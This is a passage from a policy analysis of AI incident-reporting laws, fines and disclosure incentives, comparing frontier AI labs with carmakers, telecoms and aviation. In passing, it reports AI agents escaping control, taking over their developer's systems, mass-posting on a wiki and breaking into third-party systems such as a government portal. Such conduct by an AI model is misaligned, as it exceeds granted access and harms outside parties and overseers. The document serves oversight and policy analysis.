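New York's new office can make rules, which may let it fill in details the statute leaves out. California's emergency office has a much narrower power, which is to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead of a report to the state.

The July attack fits the European code much better than the state laws. It was a serious cybersecurity breach, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available. The code's five-day limit for reporting such breaches would have expired around 25 July. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but whether these included the AI Office does not appear to be public. The European Commission could not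 have fined OpenAI for a late report at that point, because its power to fine model developers began on 2 August.

### Ten and a half minutes of revenue

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.002 percent of that, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue. The $3 million that New York and Illinois can impose for a repeat violation is about half an hour of revenue.

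The AI Act's highest fines, up to 7 percent of worldwide revenue, apply to prohibited uses of AI such as social scoring. Article 101 caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, about 11 days of revenue and 1,500 times California's maximum fine. The EU uses revenue from the preceding financial year, so the cap for a fast-growing company is lower than its current sales suggest.

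The difference in fines affects deterrence. Suppose that half of all concealed incidents eventually come to light. A $1 million fine then makes disclosure the cheaper choice only if disclosing the incident would cost the company less than $1 million. Almost any product delay would cost OpenAI more than that. A $1.5 billion fine raises the threshold to $1.5 billion. Even if only one concealed incident in ten came to light, the threshold would be about $167 million.

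These are maximum fines, and an authority may impose far less, as the Korean regulator did. California could also count several violations in one episode, such as a missing report and two misleading statements. But unlike the NHTSA order, SB 53 sets no daily fine, so the maximum is the same whether a report is a day late or a year late. A court can take the severity of the violation into account, but only up to that maximum.

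In California, only the attorney general can seek these fines, and only from large developers. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

Article 101 also covers a company that, even through negligence, gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with selected and redacted material. SB 53 has no specific penalty for that kind of incomplete answer.

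### The missing risk tiers

SB 53 lists the topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, lets the developer decide what to say about them, and makes the framework binding. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework called the Frontier Governance Framework. It commits the company to assessing each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger.

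OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 (first as a preview, then in full) and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says this broke SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argues that a company may choose its own rules but then has to follow them.

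OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It says the newer framework explains how those practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project objects that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the July attack had made most urgent.

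OpenAI's defence would be stronger if the new framework only described existing practice. But if OpenAI promises in the framework to assign a tier to each danger, as Forlini reports, an assessment under another document does not obviously fulfil that promise. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, but it would then still have to explain why each model's accompanying report omitted them, because SB 53 requires those reports to summarise the results of assessments made under the framework.

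If a court accepted all three alleged violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million. OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in February over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the company said then that the model had completed its full testing process and did not need the extra safeguards because it could not work independently for long periods. California does not appear to have taken action under SB 53 over either accusation. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

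The dispute could also lead companies to write vaguer frameworks that promise less, since these are harder to violate. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major lab to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

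Because of the word "could", this definition would include some failed attempts. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. It would probably not cover the thousands of posts on the German wiki, which was open to anyone, or the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which involved no third party. That takeover was an important warning sign before the July attack, so a law based on OpenAI's wording could still leave the state uninformed until an outsider had been harmed.

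OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the company's account of its support "a little funny", but welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July attack.

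### Arguments over wider reporting

The main argument for a wider duty is that nobody outside the labs knows how often models escape. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but only while under investigation. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report anything that would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures. Companies would also have to report stolen models and loss of control, even if no one was harmed.

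They also argue that voluntary disclosure brings more scrutiny on the companies that are most open. OpenAI's experience supports this, since a senator used its own technical report against it. Requiring competitors to report similar incidents would reduce that disadvantage.

A wider reporting duty also has drawbacks. Engineers who are trying to stop an attack may have to spend time on paperwork, and many minor reports can hide the serious ones. California's DMV dropped its disengagement reports for driverless cars partly because they included so many routine events. A company might also test its models less thoroughly if it had to report every problem it found.

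Most of these costs depend on how legislators write the rules. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice during an emergency and a full report afterwards, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. They would set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting risks by not looking for them. They would also give officials the power to investigate, because a short first report will rarely contain everything the government needs. The Cruise case suggests that this power is probably the most important of their proposals for dealing with incomplete disclosure.

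California's legislative year ended with the governor's signing deadline on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). OpenAI had made its request in the last days of the session. The gap was probably still open in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the tasks ahead for California. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend by January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but it does not require a review of the definition of an incident.

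### Federal pressure and federal proposals

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws, threatening in a December 2025 executive order to withhold money from states whose rules conflict with national policy. Colorado, Utah and Texas repealed or narrowed some of their legislation, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, but California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

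In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would base a federal system on the three states' approach. If the bill kept the states' definition of an incident, the same gap would exist nationwide. Congressman Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, also prefers federal regulation and wants a national institute to regulate the type of training he blames for the July attack.

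In October, the White House instructed AI companies to notify the government of incidents immediately, which is faster than any of the statutes require. But an announcement alone can't create a civil fine. A company that ignores the instruction risks losing official goodwill, but it faces no set penalty unless Congress passes a law or the government writes the duty into its contracts.

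## Which penalties changed disclosure, and which of them frontier labs face

The ten companies in the table disclosed incidents late, incompletely or misleadingly, or face accusations that they did. The time to the first penalty runs from when the company knew of the incident to the first official sanction for how the company handled it.

| Company | What it withheld or delayed | Who exposed it | Time to first penalty | Largest fine or settlement | Largest other loss | Later disclosure |
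|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Its car had dragged a pedestrian | Another agency and the press | 3 weeks | $1.5 million | Its driverless permits | Corrected four older crash reports |
| Tesla | Crash reports, months late | NHTSA | None so far | None | None tied to late reports | Released 17 robotaxi crash accounts |
| Intuitive Surgical | Safety fixes and some injuries | The FDA and outside researchers | 21 months (warning letter) | None | $82.4 million for injury claims | Reports more than doubled, mostly before the letter |
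| Uber | Theft of 57 million user records | Its new chief executive | Under 2 years | $148 million | Its security chief's conviction | New managers disclosed the breach |
| Yahoo | Theft affecting 500 million accounts | Yahoo, almost 2 years later | 3 years 4 months | $35 million | $350 million off its sale price | New owner tripled the count for another breach |
| Boeing | A safety problem in 737 MAX software | Investigations after a second crash | Almost 4 years | $200 million | None separable from the crashes | None known |
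| SK Telecom | Prompt notice to customers | SK Telecom | 4 months | $97 million | Lost revenue | None known |
| KT | Malware on its servers | Forensic investigators | 28 months | $38 million | Waived contract fees | Handed over some logs once caught |
| Coupang | Prompt notice, and logs it deleted | Government investigators | 7 months | About $277 million | Vouchers with a face value of $1.1 billion | None known |
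| OpenAI | Earlier escapes, wiki posts and the Medicare break-in | OpenAI, outside researchers and Australia's government | None so far | None | None separable from the incidents | Voluntary framework and six reports |

Many of the larger sums were not penalties for poor disclosure. The Korean fines mostly punished weak security, and the states that settled with Uber were also concerned about the breach itself. OpenAI has paid nothing so far, but *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California began its investigation after the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had publicly admitted causing.

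Tesla, Intuitive, Uber and OpenAI began to disclose more before any authority penalised them. Only Cruise and Intuitive clearly improved their reporting under an official order or warning. In both cases, the regulator also checked the company's corrections.

### The choice to conceal

A company that knows of an incident nobody else has noticed can disclose it at a cost D, or hide it and run a risk p of exposure. Exposure brings a fine F and other losses L, which include whatever repairs and claims the company still owes. Concealment is cheaper on average when:

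p × (F + L) < D

Suppose, hypothetically, that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $50 million. A $2 million fine alone would not deter concealment, because even certain exposure would cost less than disclosure. If exposure also brought $1 billion in other losses, concealment would cost more on average than disclosure once the probability of exposure (p) exceeded about 5 percent. The table shows results for other figures.

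| Cost of disclosing (D) | Fine (F) | Other losses if exposed (L) | Disclosure is cheaper if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 million | None | Never |
| $50 million | $2 million | $1 billion | 5.0% |
| $50 million | $20 million | $1 billion | 4.9% |
| $25 million | $2 million | $1 billion | 2.5% |
| $950 million | $2 million | $1 billion | 95% |

Increasing the fine tenfold hardly changes the threshold, while halving the cost of disclosure halves it. A regulator can therefore do more to encourage disclosure by being lenient with companies that disclose than by adding a few million dollars to a fine.

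In the last row, $900 million of the other losses come from customers who would leave over the incident itself. They would also leave if the company disclosed it, so disclosure now costs $950 million, and concealment has the lower expected cost unless exposure is almost certain. Large losses deter concealment only if companies can avoid them by disclosing, and Yahoo could not have avoided much of its price cut that way.

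### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a company as one person who knows everything and has time to think. At Blackbaud and OpenAI, the people who made public statements or important decisions did not know what colleagues had found. A larger fine can't directly deter a decision that nobody consciously made, though it can give a company a reason to build better internal reporting.

Haste also affects what companies disclose. Cruise's staff wrote their inaccurate statement for reporters within hours of the crash, when they still believed it, and then found it hard to abandon. A penalty that might come three years later has little influence on decisions made that quickly.

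Executives' incentives can differ from their company's. A manager who reveals a failure may lose their job within weeks, while shareholders pay any fine, perhaps after the manager has left. The manager may therefore want to hide an incident that the company would do better to disclose. The threat of prosecution discourages hiding it, but only for managers who expect to get caught. Uber's new chief executive did not face this conflict because the failure happened under his predecessors.

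### Hidden cyberattacks and share prices

Some of the best evidence on concealment comes from cyber-attacks that companies hid and outsiders later discovered. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, summarises their study of attacks on publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared share-price changes for attacks that companies had disclosed themselves and attacks that customers, hackers or other outsiders had revealed.

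| Average fall in share value | Company disclosed the attack | Outsiders discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| First three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| First month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The difference over a month is 2.84 percentage points, or about $1.4 billion for a company worth $50 billion, which is far more than most of the fines above. It can't all be read as a punishment for concealment, because the hidden attacks were also worse, both by the companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach.

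Researchers estimated from the two sets of price falls that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. Below that level, managers keep quiet because silence arouses little suspicion. The estimate depends on a model of how managers and investors reason, so the exact figure is less certain than the pattern. It also can't include attacks that never became public.

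Companies that hid attacks had fewer analysts following them, weaker corporate governance and a lower risk of lawsuits. The researchers estimated lawsuit risk by whether a company was in the high-tech industry, a crude measure because technology companies differ from others in many ways. They also suspect that companies stay silent mainly because lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Lawsuits can therefore discourage disclosure by making it expensive, or encourage it by making concealment even more expensive if exposed.

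### Deadlines and discovery dates

A reporting deadline usually runs from the day a company discovers an incident, and the company normally supplies that date. In *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, Lin and She (2025) looked for signs that some companies misreport it. They took 250 significant incidents from 2010 to 2021 and tracked share sales by company insiders for 45 trading days before and after the reported discovery date. Unusually heavy selling before that date would suggest that insiders already knew about the breach.

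Insiders' sales rose sharply in the ten days before the reported discovery and then returned to normal. Extra sales, worth about $1 million on average, preceded 24 percent of the incidents. Similar companies in the same industries that had never had an incident showed no comparable rise. By selling, the insiders avoided later losses of 4.8 percent over 180 days.

This evidence is indirect, because an executive who heard early rumours might have sold shares before the security team confirmed anything. In that case, the reported date could be honest and the real offence would be the share sale. But companies with suspicious dates also tended to file near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail, as one would expect if they had gained extra time. Suspicious dates were more common for severe incidents and where a deadline applied, and less common at companies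 with strong internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits.

Clear reporting rules still seem to help. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on an undisclosed attack when state law plainly required them to report it. When the duty depended more on managers' judgment, they were inclined to trade on attacks they had withheld. The federal test of whether an incident is "material" leaves a great deal to judgment.

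The SEC's four-day rule shows the limits of a deadline tied to such a test. Debevoise (2025), a law firm, counted only 26 companies that had reported an incident under the new item by February 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect. Paul Hastings' higher count included voluntary filings under other items. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) and Paul Hastings both found that companies reported quickly but gave little detail.

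### Customers who stay and managers who hoard

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no evidence that revenue fell at a large American retailer after a major breach was announced. The study tested whether customers punish a company once they hear about a breach, as lawmakers have often assumed. It analysed revenue from 302 stores over 20 weeks around the announcement, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between groups. It also found no evidence of a fall when stores were grouped by their earlier sales.

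This result comes from one retailer, and shoppers may forgive a shop more readily than they would forgive a bank or a mobile carrier. But if customers mostly stay, disclosure hurts a company less than managers fear, and managers who understood this would have less reason to hide a breach.

In *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024) studied companies as American states adopted these laws at different times. They found that the laws increased the risk of a sudden crash in a company's share price. They attribute this to managers storing up other bad news because they worry that investors will overreact to a compulsory breach notice, with a crash following when the stored news gets out. They inferred the hoarding from share prices rather than observing it directly, but their result suggests that a duty to disclose one kind of failure can make a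 company less candid about others.

### One press release and 210 inspections

The evidence for publicity as a general deterrent is stronger. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious violations, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. Cases just above and just below the cutoff tend to be alike, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) treats which side a case fell on as almost random.

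After OSHA issued a press release, other workplaces complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. According to Duke's Sanford School, where Johnson teaches, OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and the effect appeared at nearby facilities.

The study measured safety rather than disclosure, and a company might respond to bad publicity by hiding its violations better. Injuries also fell, which makes concealment less likely to be the full explanation, though employers can under-report injuries too. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, such as demands for higher pay for dangerous work. This pressure differs from the risk of losing customers, and it may matter more at an AI company whose researchers could easily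 find work with a competitor.

### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have long argued that people report more when they don't fear punishment. Denmark is an unusually clear example because it tried publication first. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of pilots' and operators' safety reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level (Christensen, 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). The country's accident investigators also stopped giving the authority additional information.

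Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously, and a new system began in August 2001. People in aviation had to report safety problems, the authorities could not lawfully disclose the reports, and prosecutors could not use a report against the person who filed it. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records that reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent in the first two years. Air traffic staff also began to report a type of event the authority had not heard about. Reports settled at about 3,700 a year in total.

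Denmark introduced the duty, the secrecy and the immunity together, so we can't tell from the increase which of them mattered most. The earlier collapse is better evidence for secrecy, since publication was the main change. There is also some evidence that the reports made flying safer. The authority ran a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission, and reported cases in private flying fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Total reporting stayed fairly steady, which makes it less likely that pilots had stopped reporting incursions.

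American airlines have similar schemes for their staff. According to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*, one covers staff at 262 operators, including pilots, mechanics and flight attendants. Another, which the FAA has run with NASA since 1976, offers confidentiality and limited immunity from enforcement.

Some researchers want to adapt this approach to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, endorses Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU's AI Act would work better if it separated incident reporting from liability and gave investigations to an independent body. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that safe harbours, which protect those who report, can help.

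The Danish law protects the person who reports, typically someone who made or saw a mistake. It defined a reportable event as one that had not led to an accident or a formal "incident". A pilot who admits to misreading an instruction has little in common with a board that keeps quiet about a break-in, because the pilot may fear losing a licence, while the company may be protecting a product launch or a share sale.

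The FAA does offer leniency to companies through its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline that reports its own violation can avoid a civil penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the airline reported it immediately and before the FAA found out, and the airline stops the violation and fixes the cause. These conditions exclude most of the conduct in the cases above. For instance, Uber and KT waited too long, and KT also deleted evidence.

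DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014) found that 98 percent of the main commercial carriers had taken part in the FAA's disclosure programme since 2008. But of the 110 disclosures the auditors examined, 77 contained no details of any follow-up by an FAA inspector. One inspector accepted three reports of flights with too few attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar reports from the same airline.

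The programme can also excuse companies that should not qualify. In 2008 the auditors criticised the FAA for letting Southwest Airlines repeatedly disclose violations without ensuring that the airline fixed them. A later FAA investigation found that the office overseeing Southwest had wrongly accepted several more events into a disclosure programme, including two accidents in 2019.

There is therefore good evidence that leniency gets honest mistakes reported, especially by individuals. To work for companies, it needs an inspector who checks the repairs and a real penalty for those that don't come forward. In the formula, leniency lowers D and punishment raises F, so a regulator can use both. Korea's new rules do this by reducing fines for a quick response and increasing them for a failure to report.

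### How well each penalty works

Conditions that a regulator supervises have the best record of changing disclosure, though that record is short. Cruise corrected its old crash reports under a consent order, and the FDA rejected Intuitive's first attempt at new procedures before accepting a better one. Unlike fines, these conditions specify what the company must report and assign someone to check it.

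Suspending Cruise's permit was the fastest penalty and cost the company more than any fine. Soon afterwards, Cruise replaced its leaders and published an investigation. But this is one case, the crash might have led to a suspension even if Cruise had disclosed it fully, and the company closed before anyone could see whether its new openness would last. A regulator may also hesitate to use a penalty that can end a business.

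Two statistical studies link a higher risk of lawsuits to more honest disclosure. Neither could assign that risk at random, so the link may not be causal. Lawsuits may also discourage disclosure, since plaintiffs suing Tesla used the company's own crash reports to argue for punitive damages.

Little evidence shows that the fines in the table improved disclosure, but most of them were a poor test of whether fines can, because they were tiny, came years later or punished something other than the disclosure failure. A large fine reserved for concealment might work better. Korea's higher maximum fine and its 30 percent surcharge for failing to report may eventually provide a fairer test, if the regulator uses them.

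The effect of prosecution on disclosure is even harder to judge. Joseph Sullivan's conviction frightened security officers, but nobody appears to have measured whether they reported more breaches afterwards. The threat of losing customers seems the least dependable penalty, since customers may not leave, and those who do may be reacting to the incident as much as to the company's failure to disclose it.

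New reporting duties have changed behaviour more visibly, though many of the extra reports contain little detail. Lin and She's findings suggest that a regulator should also check when the company actually discovered the incident.

### No permit to suspend

Frontier labs do not need an operating permit like the one Cruise lost. OpenAI sought the US government's approval before releasing its most powerful model, which gives officials some leverage over a launch. But if officials refused approval, OpenAI could still sell its existing products and run internal tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

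The closest equivalent is Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That could be very expensive for a lab, but the power covers models on the European market and would be hard to apply to an incident involving an unreleased one. The court order California is seeking could cover OpenAI's tests directly, but only if the state wins its case.

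Supervised conditions transfer more easily to frontier labs. The FTC could reach a settlement like Uber's with a lab that holds no permit, and it wouldn't need a new law. But it would first have to find a violation, and would then need staff who could tell a complete account of an AI incident from a selective one.

Labs with public shareholders, which now include Anthropic, also face some of the pressures that Amir and colleagues associated with disclosure, such as scrutiny from analysts and lawsuits from shareholders. These pressures apply mainly to incidents that investors consider material.

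### Few outside witnesses

The low probability of exposure is the biggest obstacle, because an incident on a developer's own servers may leave evidence only in the developer's logs. Even the victim of a break-in may not notice it, as happened with Australia's Medicare portal.

Even a very large fine can fail to deter concealment if discovery is unlikely. The EU could fine a company of OpenAI's size up to about $1.5 billion. If disclosure would cost $50 million, that fine alone makes disclosure cheaper than concealment once the chance of exposure passes 3.3 percent. At a 1 percent chance, the expected fine is only $15 million, so concealment is still cheaper.

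So measures that raise the odds of discovery are likely to improve disclosure more than higher fines would. They include evaluators with access to a lab's records, auditors, protection for employees who speak up, and regulators who can demand logs without waiting for a report. Labs have begun to admit evaluators voluntarily, but on terms the labs negotiate themselves.

Outsiders found the wiki posts and the Hugging Face intrusion, both of which involved other people's systems. Escapes onto the internet are therefore probably more likely to be exposed than misbehaviour inside a lab. A company could respond by improving its containment, which would be welcome, but outsiders would then see less of what its models attempt.

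### Customers, staff and definitions

A business that has built its software around one lab's model may have to rewrite and retest that software before switching. It also has no obviously safer alternative, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted similar incidents. These obstacles weaken the threat that customers will leave, which was already doubtful at Hydari's retailer, where shoppers could simply have gone to another store.

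Employees may have more influence. The employers Johnson studied improved safety because they feared how their workers would react, and labs depend heavily on a few specialists. But staff can react only to incidents they know about, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make others less willing to raise them.

The definition of an incident is also in dispute. OpenAI said after the wiki posts that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and California had already decided that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A penalty for failing to report has no force if the company can reasonably argue that the event was not a reportable incident.

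The uncertainty is smaller in Europe than OpenAI's statement implied. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, although the Commission would not say when. If the report arrived before the researchers published their findings, a legal duty had led OpenAI to inform a regulator while the public knew nothing. A later report would be much weaker evidence that the duty works.

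In Amir and colleagues' work on insider trading, managers behaved better under a clear duty than under one that depended on their own judgment. A definition of an incident based on observable events, such as a model gaining access to a system without permission, would leave less room for judgment than one based on whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased, but it would also bring in more trivial reports.

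### The case for publicity and competition

Opponents of heavier penalties can point out that frontier labs have already disclosed a good deal without them. OpenAI published a technical report and a disclosure framework, and Anthropic searched its own records and announced what it found. Labs compete for customers and researchers who care about safety, and rivals are quick to demand more details, as Forlini reported after the July attack.

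On this view, large fines could make matters worse, because they would bring lawyers into every decision about what to publish, and a lab might run fewer tests if each one could create a liability. The argument has some support from Denmark, where people reported far less when they could no longer count on confidentiality. Johnson's study also shows that publicity can change the conduct of companies it did not target.

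The main difficulty with this view is that the labs made their most important admissions after someone else had spoken. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the law should ensure the public hears about the next incident, whichever company causes it. Competition can also discourage disclosure, as it may have done for KT, if a lab that admits a problem loses customers to a rival that says nothing.

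Denmark's system also depended on a legal duty to report, so it is better evidence for confidential reporting to a regulator than for voluntary disclosure by companies. The press releases Johnson studied described violations that government inspectors had found during workplace visits. No agency routinely inspects frontier labs' test systems that way, so publicity about those systems depends largely on what the labs release, what employees leak and the traces their models leave on other people's computers.
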